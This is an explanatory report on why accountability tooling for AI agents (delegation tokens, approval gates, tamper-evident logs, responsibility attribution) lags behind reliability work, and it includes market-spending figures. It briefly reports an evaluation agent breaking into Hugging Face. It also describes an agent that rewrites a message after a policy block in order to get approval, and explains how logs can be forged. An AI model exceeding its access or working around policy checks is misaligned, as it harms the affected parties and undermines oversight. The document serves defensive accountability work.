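# Why accountability tooling for AI agents lags behind work on model reliability

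## Reliability, accountability and what "underbuilt" means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending email or making payments, with limited human direction. Companies that build and run agents can invest in their reliability and their accountability. Reliability work is research and products meant to make an agent do the right thing more often, including training, evaluation and robustness. Accountability tooling establishes who authorised an agent's action, what the agent did and who is answerable for it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditable Agents* that the field "has invested heavily in making agents capable and safe", and that the urgent question now is whether anyone can answer for what agents do.

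One case, adapted from theirs, shows the difference. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email, gets an employee's approval and sends the message. The next day a stranger reports that the email contained somebody else's private data. The company that built the agent is the developer, the organisation that put it to work is the deployer, and the employee it wrote the email for is the user. The customer whose data leaked has a contract with the deployer. The stranger and, say, a relative listed in the customer's record as an emergency contact are outsiders, people the agent affects who have no contract with its developer or deployer.

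Sending email to the wrong recipient is an old mistake, and it was again the most common type of breach in Guernsey in early 2026, according to ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics*, a quarterly count by the island's data regulator. In a similar case in Singapore that April, an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a food company, asked a generative AI tool for a program to send marketing emails in batches. The resulting code showed each batch of 1,000 customers one another's addresses, exposing more than 95,000 in total. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) reports that the employee had tested the program by checking activity logs without looking at the test email, and that no supervisor reviewed the work. This is not quite an agent case, because a person started the program, but it is still an example of a fault that checking the logs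 did not reveal.

### How often it happens, and who answers for it

Reliability researchers can estimate how often an agent would send private data to the wrong person. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one of them a simulated customer-service desk, and ran every task five times. They measured consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs), robustness (whether it copes with a reworded request or a failing tool), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety, by which they mean only how often and how badly it breaks the rules.

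Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. The safety score is 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation), with the worst violations at severity 1. An email agent that leaks data in one run out of a thousand, always with maximum severity, would score 0.999. They leave the safety score out of their overall average because the average would hide rare disasters. Over 24 months of model releases, they found small gains in overall reliability, although the newest models broke the rules markedly less often.

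A deployer needs a rate like that to decide whether to switch the agent on. Once the email has gone out, though, the customer wants to know who allowed it, what happened and who must put it right, and none of those answers can be worked out from a score of 0.999.

Two tools help establish who allowed an agent's action. A delegation credential is a signed, limited permission showing that a person or organisation authorised an agent to act. It might allow the agent to write to customers about their own accounts until the end of the month. An approval gate holds an agent's action until a person or a rule allows it. An ordinary access key can identify the program making a call, but it neither shows who authorised the task nor holds the action for approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an "attribution gap", in which a call to another system carries a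 valid credential from a known program and passes every formal check, but can't be traced to a task that a human authorised.

To find out what happened, an investigator needs a provenance record of the inputs, tools, permissions and steps that led to an action or output. The term "provenance" became familiar through deepfakes, where it referred to a picture's origin and any changes to it. For agents, Wee (2026) writes in *Trust by design*, the problem is what a system did and under whose authority. A sparse record can hide important steps. In one version of the email case that Nian and colleagues give, the agent first tries to send a different message, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the content and gets approval on the second attempt. A log with only the database query and the final email would show no sign of the blocked attempt. If the log also has no field for approvals,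 an investigator can't tell from it whether the agent broke a rule requiring one, however detailed the log is otherwise.

The deployer also keeps the log, and may have reasons to edit it. A tamper-evident log lets others detect later changes. In one common design, each entry carries a digital fingerprint computed partly from the entry before it, so if someone alters an entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. Nian and colleagues list this kind of integrity as one of five conditions for a defensible audit.

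Accountability also involves establishing who must put a failure right. Attribution means linking an action to the agent, component, person or organisation responsible for it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework, requires an agent's record to distinguish who requested an action, which agent planned it and which one carried it out, because an agent acting for a user is not the user. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a method for recovering chains of evidence from an agent's history, but warns that these chains do not assign responsibility to individuals.

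The law decides who is responsible, and in Singapore that tends to be the deployer. Singapore's data regulator, the PDPC, found no malfunction in the AI tool that Bee Cheng Hiang's employee had used, and pointed instead to the company's weak testing and lack of supervisory checks. The company notified the affected customers and gave a voluntary undertaking to improve, which the regulator accepted. Khatri, Seetoh and Huang (2026) summarise another PDPC decision as saying that an organisation that hires someone else to process personal data must protect the data as if it were doing the processing itself. PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd*, which concerns a different email breach, adds that an employer cannot simply trust its staff to be careful. So the deployer of the email agent would probably have to put things right even without a usable record.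 A good record would matter more for later questions, such as whether the deployer has a claim against the developer, or whether the fault lay with the approver or with what the approval screen showed.

Outsiders may first have to find out whose agent acted, since many agent actions, unlike a company email, carry no name. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, define agent attribution as determining, from an observed interaction, which operator deployed the agent. The evidence is split between the person affected, who sees the messages or traffic, and the company hosting the underlying model, which holds logs tied to a customer account among those of many simultaneous sessions. In their example, an agent from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, and the connection emerged only when the two companies' separate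 investigations converged. Two months after disclosing the incident, OpenAI was still working out the full scope of its agents' activity, according to Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers pose the same difficulty and that existing methods of investigation suffice for single incidents, but they worry about the volume of incidents.

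### Changing the agent, or building around it

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between system-level interventions, which change the agent itself through training or better prompts, for instance, and agent infrastructure, the technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape its dealings with the world. They compare agents to drivers, with system-level interventions corresponding to driver training and infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras. The two are often complementary, since even a well-trained driver needs traffic lights. For the email agent, a developer could train the model to compare the address with the customer record, or the deployer could install a gate that holds every message containing customer data.

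The traffic comparison is useful partly because the division between a car and the infrastructure around it does not exactly match the division between reliability and accountability. Roundabouts reduce crashes without identifying anyone, while speed cameras both deter speeding and identify the car. Licence plates, which Chan and colleagues liken to tying an agent to a legal identity, do nothing to steer the car. The infrastructure they describe also includes protocols that agents use to communicate and make commitments to one another, most of which are not accountability tooling. So although nearly all accountability tooling sits around the agent, much of the infrastructure there is meant to prevent mistakes.

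### Sorting the borderline cases

Purpose is therefore a better basis for counting than location. A tool counts as accountability tooling if, after a particular email has gone wrong, its output helps to establish who authorised that email, what the agent did or who is answerable. If it only measures or lowers the chance of the next bad email, it is reliability work. A product that does both goes into a separate category when nobody can sensibly split the money.

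| Item | Counted as | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation and benchmarks | Reliability work | They measure behaviour over many test runs and hold no evidence about a given customer's email |
| Delegation credentials, provenance records, tamper-evident logs | Accountability tooling | They supply evidence about a particular action |
| Approval gate that records who allowed what | Accountability tooling | The record outlasts the decision |
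| Confirmation prompt that leaves no record | Reliability work | It can catch an error but cannot show who let one through |
| Observability | Separately | The same data serve repair and investigation |
| Agent security | Separately | It blocks harmful actions and also controls identity and permission |

Approval gates are the hardest entry to classify. Rabanser and colleagues treat human review as a backstop for unreliable agents, which would put every gate on the reliability side. Chan and colleagues point out that a review system can also record that a user explicitly approved an action that later harmed someone. The table therefore gives approval gates two rows, depending on whether they keep such a record.

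Observability means tools that let an operator see what its own agents are doing, mainly to find faults and improve performance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a single audit log for incident response, compliance and debugging, and a company that buys such a log has no reason to record how much it spent on each purpose. Yet an observability product can fall well short of accountability. Nian and colleagues describe a dashboard that records prompts and tool names but not approvals or the caller's identity, and that has no protection against editing. Agent security also overlaps with accountability, since a product that stops an attacker from hijacking the email agent may also check whose permission the agent is using. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their definition of reliability, which is another reason not to count security as part of it.

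Counting observability and security as accountability work could make that side look well funded, while counting them as reliability work would make the gap look larger than it is. Treating them as separate categories at least shows how much of any imbalance depends on how the work is classified.

### Less money, less mature, or underbuilt

Someone who says that accountability tooling lags may mean that it gets less money than reliability work, that it is less mature, or that society has too little of it. People often conflate these claims, but each needs different evidence.

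Funding rounds, budgets and grants are evidence for or against the claim about money. Maturity depends on whether the tools exist, work together and hold up in use, and most of the evidence from Nian and colleagues is about maturity. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against undetected changes, and a scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings. The scan is indirect evidence because it looked for security flaws rather than missing records. It also used the team's own software and covered no commercial products. The tools may also be immature because the field is new. Chocron and colleagues believe their 2026 paper is the first to define agent attribution as a separate security problem, and a field that new would look unfinished even in a healthy market. Reliability work is also far from finished, given the small gains Rabanser and colleagues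 found.

Accountability tooling is underbuilt if the total benefit of adding a little more, across everyone affected, would exceed its cost. Only this is a claim of market failure, meaning that private incentives lead to less, or more, of something than would be best for everyone affected. Let q be the amount of tooling, C(q) its cost, B₁(q) the benefit to the companies that pay for it and B₂(q) the benefit to everybody else. Companies that consider only their own benefits and costs stop where B₁′(q) = C′(q), that is, where a little more tooling would bring them just what it costs. The best level overall is where B₁′(q) + B₂′(q) = C′(q). If other people would still gain from more tooling when the companies stop, then, with the usual diminishing returns, the companies have stopped too early. More tooling can also harm other people, making B₂′ negative. Detailed logs of the email agent would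 hold more customer data, which could leak, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with rules on collecting as little personal data as possible.

Spending alone cannot show whether a tool is underbuilt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signed log of the email agent's actions would cost the deployer $100,000 a year and save it $60,000 in investigations. The deployer does not buy it, so its spending on the log is zero regardless of what the log is worth to others. If customers and outsiders would have gained $70,000 from quicker answers and remedies, the decision leaves everyone together $30,000 worse off, and the log is underbuilt. If they would have gained only $20,000, the deployer was right not to buy it.

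There is no reason to expect a well-functioning market to spend equally on reliability and accountability. Training a model can cost far more than keeping a log, even when a company does the right amount of both. Demand may differ too. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI, so companies could be spending heavily on reliability because their customers ask for it. To show that accountability tooling is underbuilt, one has to identify who would gain from it without paying, or what prevents a willing buyer from getting it, and then give reasons to think the lost benefit is larger than the cost.

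## How an agent's action is authorised, recorded and traced

An employee delegated the task that led to the misdirected email. The agent asked to send the message, software checked the request against the company's rules, the employee approved it, and a log stored the result. An investigator the next day has to rely on whatever records those steps left.

### Delegating the task

The employee starts by giving the agent a delegation credential. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building it on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols that let people log in to one site with an account from another, or let a calendar service read their airline bookings. The employee logs in with an identity provider, a service that verifies people's identities, and registers the agent there. This produces three tokens, small files that other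 services can verify. One describes the employee, and another describes the agent. The third, the delegation token, refers to both of them and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the employee has withdrawn it.

The employee signs the delegation token digitally, using a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the token since. A mail server that receives the token can therefore check who authorised which agent, for what and until when.

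An agent that sends one customer's data to somebody else may have used only resources that its valid token permits. South and colleagues separate limits on resources, such as "may read the customer table and use the mail server", from limits on tasks, such as "may write to customers about their own accounts". Ordinary software can enforce limits on resources because it can list the tables and servers, but limits on tasks are much harder to write as exact rules. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate the employee's plain-language instructions into exact rules for the employee to review, but they concede that reviewers may miss subtle errors. The limits also have no effect if the service at the other end, such as the mail server, ignores them.

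The agent may hand part of the job to another agent, such as one that looks up addresses. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), some credentials use cryptography to stop each new holder from widening the permission it received. Withdrawing permission is more complicated when several people share an agent. In VERA, one of the designs in the survey, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation is valid, so the address agent could still work for a colleague after this employee withdrew permission.

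A credential that lasts until the end of the month can authorise a wrong message as well as a right one. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a stricter method for payments, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate covering the contents of a particular transaction. A hash, the type of digital fingerprint used in tamper-evident logs, ties the mandate to the transaction. The paper also proposes credentials that work only once. If the employee signed a credential for one exact message to one exact address, the agent could not use it for another. But the employee would then have to see every message before signing, so the credential would amount to an approval gate.

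### Checking the request

Once the draft is ready, the agent makes a tool call, a structured request that specifies the email tool and supplies the address and text. A policy decision point, a service that applies the company's rules, evaluates the call before it runs. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), this service receives the organisation's name, the caller's identity and role, the tool, its arguments, the destination and some counts of recent calls. One of the paper's example rules requires a delegated call to identify the grant that authorises it, which would link the email to the employee's credential.

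The decision point in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval". The system then stores the input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that matches the request to its record. The policy version matters because the company may have changed its rules by the time anyone investigates.

In that system, a software library wraps each tool so every call goes to the decision point first. If a programmer forgot to wrap the email tool, its calls would skip the check and leave no record of a decision. The rules may also miss a wrong address. A list of approved destination servers would not catch one at an ordinary email provider, but a rule comparing the recipient with the address in the customer's file would, provided the check received both. Rules about meaning, such as one against revealing anything that could identify a customer,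 are harder still, and Nian and colleagues list them as an open research problem.

These checks need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a checking layer built by members of their team. It scans the arguments of each call, applies the company's rules and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and only 1% of calls took longer than 23.1 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, such as database look-ups and file reads, and blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set. The delay would probably be similar elsewhere, because it depends mostly on the software. The error rates are less certain, since real traffic may be quite different from the test calls and nobody outside the team has repeated the tests.

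### Approving the message

If the result is "require approval", the call waits for a person. The gate should then record who decided, when and about what. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) specifies approval entries that hold the decision-maker, the reasons, the scope, any conditions and references to supporting documents. These entries are designed for decisions about models and datasets, such as releasing a new version, but the same fields would suit an email. The entry for an email also needs a hash of the message that the employee saw. Without one, the log could show a genuine approval even though the agent sent a different message.

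People who see too many requests start approving them without looking, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". At the error rate in the Aegis test, an agent making 10,000 harmless calls a day would set off 120 false alarms. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine actions and prompts only for rare or sensitive ones, although they admit it can be hard to tell which actions are sensitive. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a working program that records and restricts agents on a person's own computer. PunkGo gives each agent a limited budget for actions and counts held requests against that budget, which discourages repeated attempts.

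Even a good approval entry shows only that the employee approved the message, not whether they read the address. An investigator would also want a copy of what the approval screen displayed, especially if the screen hid or truncated the address.

### Writing the log

In the hash chain that Ojewale and colleagues built, the hash of entry i is:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word GENESIS. A log of the email might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

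| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10:02, agent reads customer record | GENESIS | 7a1c |
| 2 | 10:04, employee approves message to address A | 7a1c | e93b |
| 3 | 10:05, agent sends message to address B | e93b | 52d0 |

From the log, it appears that the address changed after the approval. Suppose a manager wants the leak to look like the employee's mistake and changes "address A" to "address B" in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 08fd, which does not match the stored e93b, and a verification program would report the mismatch. The manager could store 08fd instead, but entry 3 still contains e93b. Changing that too gives entry 3 a new hash, c614, and makes the forged chain consistent. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 52d0, could then detect the forgery, by seeing that the log now ends in c614.

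Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the manager removes entry 3, the two remaining entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but an auditor can detect that the last entries are missing only if they already know the final hash or how many entries to expect.

Digital signatures help if the person who might alter the log lacks the signing key. If the employee signs entry 2 with a personal key, the manager cannot validly sign the altered version. If the company's server signs every entry, whoever controls the server's key can also sign forged ones. Zhang acknowledges this limit in PunkGo, where someone with full administrative access could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the log. The usual remedies are to lodge the latest hash with an outside party or to run the logger on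 protected hardware, but PunkGo does neither yet. Signing the log after a complaint would not solve the problem because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a late signature cannot show that nobody edited the log beforehand.

PunkGo arranges its entries in a Merkle tree rather than a chain. The program combines the hashes of neighbouring entries, then keeps combining the results until a single hash, called the root, covers the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the company supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof contains 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports. With a chain, the checker would have to work through the entries one by one. With a tree, the company could prove to the stranger who received the email that its record of the message was in the log, without handing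 over records about other customers.

Tamper protection takes very little processing time. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports that writing a hash-chained record takes 0.73 microseconds, and PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second with a median delay below 1.3 milliseconds. However, a hash chain protects only recorded entries, so it doesn't prevent an entry from being false or missing from the start. *No Decision Without a Record* studies one safeguard against missing entries, in which the system fails closed and the agent gets no decision unless the evidence for it has been stored.

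### What the investigator needs

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an audit should deliver, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with a rule or violated it, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is what protects the evidence from alteration. Each part depends on a separate condition, which has its own measures.

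The sparse log discussed earlier, which shows only the database query and the final sending and not the blocked first attempt, can illustrate how the measures work. In this example, the log is stored in an ordinary editable database and names the program but not the employee. Four actions mattered: the query, the first attempt to send, the approval and the final sending. With the block and the rewriting, the run had six phases. The company has two rules, that customer data may leave only with prior approval and that all mail must go through the company's server.

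| Condition | Auditor's question | Main measure | Score of the sparse log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record | 2 of 4 |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases visible in the record | 2 of 6 |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle | 1 of 2 |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain back to the person who started them | 0 of 4 |
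| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed entries) | 0 |

Another measure of action recoverability is the share of necessary details the log keeps for each recorded action. A log that notes "database call" every time but never the query or the data it returned would score perfectly for including actions and close to zero for detail. Lifecycle coverage also has a measure of how much of the run is missing, because an unrecorded phase could last one step or a thousand.

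The approval rule is the one that an auditor cannot check from this log. The auditor would need to know what kind of data the email contained, whether anyone approved it, and when. Nian and colleagues prove that if even one required field is absent from every entry that could bear on a rule, the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". If the log has no field for approvals, a run in which the employee approved the email produces the same log as an otherwise identical run in which nobody did, so no analysis of the log can distinguish them. The company can add the field for future emails, but it cannot recover the missing approval record for this one.

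Even if the log has a field for approvals, a missing entry for this email could mean either that nobody approved it or that the system failed to record the approval. Markers at the start and end of each phase might distinguish these cases, but Nian and colleagues leave that problem open.

They have not yet run a complete audit of a deployed agent under all five conditions, and they do not say how high each score should be. They suggest a short disclosure form, the Auditability Card, on which a developer would describe what its system records. Their evidence that current agents fall short comes from the scan of six open-source projects, which produced 617 security findings. About 64% concern tools that accept unchecked input from the language model, and 134 fell into the scanner's highest confidence tier. The projects include a simulation of human behaviour and a benchmark for machine-learning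 experiments, so not all of them are software a company would trust with customer data.

The team argues that a project with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but a project could check its inputs badly and still keep a good log. Raw counts can also overstate the number of real flaws. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automated sorting dismissed 615 of the 680 findings from a later version of the scanner as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected a deliberate choice about how much to trust plugins. OpenClaw differs from the six projects, so most of the 617 could still be real flaws.

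### When the log is missing

Sometimes only the text of the email survives, for instance after someone copies it into a ticketing system that drops everything else. If several agents wrote parts of it, an investigator may want to know which one added the private data. Members of the same team developed implicit execution tracing, which slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later slide a window along the text, score each stretch against each agent's pattern and look for points where the pattern changes.

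In tests with four to six agents, Nian and colleagues report that this method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. In a separate test with all agent identifiers removed, the share of correct attributions to agents was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the comparison methods. The second result is hard to judge, because random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The measure is probably stricter than simple accuracy, since the comparison methods scored far below that range.

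The method works only if the developer switched it on before the agents wrote anything. It can identify the agent that produced a passage but not the person who authorised it, and it cannot show whether anyone broke a rule. The tests covered accidental damage to the evidence but not deliberate rewriting to destroy the pattern.

### Dividing responsibility

Even a complete log gives only a sequence of events and does not show that one caused another, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. Asking a language model to read the log and identify the agent or step responsible for a failure is not very reliable. On Who&When, a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, the best such methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, according to *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026).

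Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose to calculate responsibility instead. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's relevant decisions were taken out:

κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same without the party's decisions)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leak had a probability of 0.9 given everything that happened. The probability would have been 0.1 if the developer's address tool had worked and 0.3 if the employee had stopped the message. Each party's contribution is the difference, which is 0.8 for the developer and 0.6 for the employee. A party bears responsibility only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, so the employee's share drops to zero if the approval screen hid the address. Hu and colleagues assign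 any responsibility the individual parties do not bear to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as standards bodies. They also split each party's share across dimensions such as law, ethics and professional standards, using weights that people have to choose for each setting.

The definition has a problem when either of two mistakes would have caused the harm on its own. Suppose two agents each attached the same private file to the email. The leak would still have happened if only one of them had attached it, so each agent's contribution is zero and all the responsibility goes to institutions.

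No one has measured these contributions for a real incident. In preliminary experiments, Hu and colleagues used the early part of an agent's run to predict whether the run would fail, and their predictors did much better than chance on four benchmarks. In a web-browsing test, runs that drifted into a poorly targeted search had a 51% risk of failure, and this typically showed up a quarter of the way through. Such a warning could help a deployer stop an agent in time. Hu and colleagues also trace the bad search to a failure by the developer of an add-on, but that is their judgement, not an experimental result.

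Audita, the system that Du and Chen built, can handle the case of the two attachments. Every agent signs its messages, and each message lists the earlier messages that prompted it and the effect it should have. After an incident, the program sets aside messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for a minimal set of messages X that would have had to be different to prevent the harm, if necessary while holding another set W as it actually was. Each member of X gets the grade

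ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Preventing the leak would mean removing both attachments, so X has two members and each agent gets a grade of 1/2. If instead the leak required both the agent's wrong address and the employee's approval, changing either would have prevented it, so the agent and the employee each get a grade of 1. The grades measure involvement and need not add up to 1. Someone who had a duty to stop the message and failed to do so can also receive a grade.

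Audita judges fault separately from causation. An employee who followed all the company's rules may have helped cause the leak without being culpable. This protects people against an attack in which an insider with a valid key arranges events so that somebody else's innocent action triggers the harm. In 600 simulated attacks, the insider always made the victim a genuine cause, and Du and Chen report that Audita never found the victim culpable.

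They also tested Audita on teams of language-model agents solving school maths problems with deliberately added faults. They measured the distance between the reported grades and the true ones, so lower is better. Audita scored 0.159 without access to the correct answers and 0.170 with it, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.223 for the best of the other methods. But Du and Chen calculated the true grades using the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, which puts any method that names a single culprit at a disadvantage. Their results on simulated accidents that were nobody's fault depend less on the theory. Audita blamed no one in these accidents, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though the instructions allowed "none" as an answer.

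Audita would be harder to use on the email. To confirm a cause, the program re-runs the incident without it, and an exact re-run requires the same model under tightly controlled conditions. A deployer that uses a model on a developer's servers usually can't control those conditions, and Audita can then offer only statistical support. On the 184 fixed logs of Who&When, which nobody can re-run, a reduced version found the right agent 40.8% of the time, below the 41.3% to 51.1% that language-model judges achieved. The exact calculation takes about a second for eight candidates, and each additional candidate doubles the computation. The findings also depend heavily on which duties the company wrote down beforehand. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

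For the email, the four approaches would each supply a different part of the answer.

| Approach | What it would establish | What it would leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South and colleagues | Which employee authorised which agent, and within what limits | What the agent did with the permission |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Which version of the model was running and who approved its release | Individual tool calls, retries and handovers between agents |
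| Hu and colleagues | How much each party contributed and could have foreseen | A tested way to estimate the contributions |
| Du and Chen | Which signed messages caused the leak and who breached a duty | Anything that happened outside the recorded channel |

### What companies can build now

A single company could build most of this chain today. Delegation tokens extend protocols already used across the internet, and working prototypes exist for policy checks, approval entries and tamper-evident logs. The prototypes are small and their makers did most of the testing, so companies would still find faults in heavy use. Most of the remaining work is ordinary engineering, such as wrapping every tool, choosing the right fields to log before anything goes wrong, and giving the log's latest hash to someone outside the company. Research is still needed on how to enforce rules that depend on the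 meaning of a message, recover evidence that someone has tried to destroy, and divide blame among several causes.

Attribution across several organisations is the least developed part. The deployer may hold the employee's approval, the developer may host the model, another vendor may supply the address tool, and a mail provider delivers the message. Each can keep a sound log, but that log covers only its own part of the action. Aegis, for example, records which program made a call and in which session, but only some of the chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues list as open problems how to capture the full chain when agents run on different software and how to reach a joint verdict when no party holds the complete record.

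Ojewale and colleagues offer a partial solution. The vendor of the address tool could publish a signed pointer to its own log entry, along with hashes and a few non-sensitive details. An auditor could then match the vendor's entry to the deployer's without seeing the vendor's data. This works only if both companies recorded the event and use matching identifiers. Whether they would agree on common identifiers is partly a commercial question.

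Even matching identifiers can mislead. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that a system whose records are each correct can still apply an unwritten rule about when two of them refer to the same thing. One of its examples is a version number that goes up with every edit to a text. If the vendor treated its agent as a new one after each edit to its instructions while the deployer treated it as the same agent throughout, an investigator joining the logs might count one agent as two.

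Audita does not avoid the problem, because it assumes that all the agents communicate through one recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off that channel, Audita could no longer detect 15.7% of the responsibility, although it did not misattribute any as a result. Between companies, much more than 31% of the coordination could happen off the recorded channel. The stranger who received the email is in an even weaker position, with no access to any of the logs.

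## Where buyers' and investors' money goes

Nobody seems to publish a total for spending on AI reliability. Market forecasters divide spending by product type, such as models, development platforms or security software, and part of the price of nearly every such product pays for reliability. For example, a developer that trains its model to compare an email address with the customer record recovers the cost through the model's price rather than a separate charge. Spending on accountability tooling is only a little easier to count. Some startups sell credentials, records or approval systems as separate products, but many companies get their logs as a feature of software they already own.

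Any comparison therefore has to rely on proxies. The closest are forecasts of what buyers will spend on AI models and platforms and on governance and security software, and startup funding rounds for investors. Both leave out what the large AI companies spend on their own products, where most reliability work probably happens.

### What customers will buy in 2026

In July, the market research company Gartner (2026) forecast that customers worldwide would spend $64.3 billion on AI models and platforms that year. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast $2.8 billion in spending on "securing AI", meaning software that protects AI systems or controls how people use them. AI governance platforms account for $275 million of that. They are the segment closest to accountability tooling because they keep an inventory of a company's AI systems, enforce its policies and collect evidence for regulators.

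| Category | 2026 spending ($ million) | Growth on 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI models and platforms | 64,252 | 63.4% |
| Securing AI, total | 2,835 | 83.0% |
| – Application security | 508 | 82.1% |
| – Usage control | 433 | 86.6% |
| – Governance platforms | 275 | 77.4% |
| – Gateways, which route a company's calls to AI models | 251 | 80.6% |
| – Other | 1,368 | 83.9% |

Customers will thus spend about $234 on models and platforms for every dollar on governance platforms. Most of the $64.3 billion for models and platforms pays for AI to do any work at all, so this ratio doesn't compare spending on reliability with spending on accountability. But if more than 0.43% of that money pays for testing and for training against errors, reliability gets more than governance platforms do, which seems very likely. The threshold rises to 4.4% when reliability is compared with everything in the securing-AI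 category, and it is much less certain that reliability spending exceeds that.

Buyers appear to care about reliability. Arunasree Cheparthi, an analyst at Gartner, says spending is moving toward providers that can show value in "cost, latency, performance and reliability", and that companies with built-in evaluation and usage tracking have an advantage.

Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published in February, gives a much higher figure for AI governance in 2026, $492 million. Neither release explains the difference. The February release is about regulatory compliance and may cover more than the platforms counted as security software in the August forecast. The growth rates also suggest that the two forecasts measure different things. The February figure would need to grow about 19% a year to pass $1 billion by 2030, as Gartner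 predicts, whereas the August forecast has governance platforms growing 68% in 2027 alone. A third estimate, from the research firm Mordor Intelligence, is about $800 million for 2026, according to Blake (2026), in *Disseqt AI Raises $8M for Enterprise AI Agent Control*. Even this highest estimate is only 1.2% of spending on models and platforms.

Gartner also forecasts spending on AI observability and governance as a single category, and that forecast has fallen. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (2026) compares successive editions and finds that the 2027 figure dropped 18.9% between December 2025 and October 2026, to $1.6 billion. Over the same period, the 2027 forecast for agentic software rose 2.5%. The blog concludes that customers will have more agents and spend less on watching them.

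The forecast for platforms that customers use to build agents also fell, by 21.5%, and the forecast for tools that keep AI systems running fell by 20.6%. The drop in that category is therefore a less worrying sign for accountability than if it had been the only one to shrink. The forecast for securing AI did not change. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $4.05T AI forecast and Forrester's Predictions 2027* (2026) reports that Gartner had already cut its 2027 forecast for data science and machine-learning platforms by 8% in July. Gartner seems to have lowered its expectations for separate AI tools generally, perhaps because it expects most agents to arrive inside software that companies already license. It also redrew some of its categories between editions, which makes small changes hard to interpret.

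### What the startups promise, and to whom

Funding totals are hard to interpret unless we know what each company sells, and the label "governance" doesn't reliably indicate that. Disseqt AI raised $8 million in November 2026 as a governance company. According to Blake, it tests agents for weaknesses before deployment and then monitors them against company policies. The one result reported in Investegate's *SVV investment in AI governance platform*, a stock-exchange notice about the round, is that a sports league's agent gave safe responses in 99% of tests, up from 80%. That is a lower error rate, so most of what Disseqt sells is reliability work.

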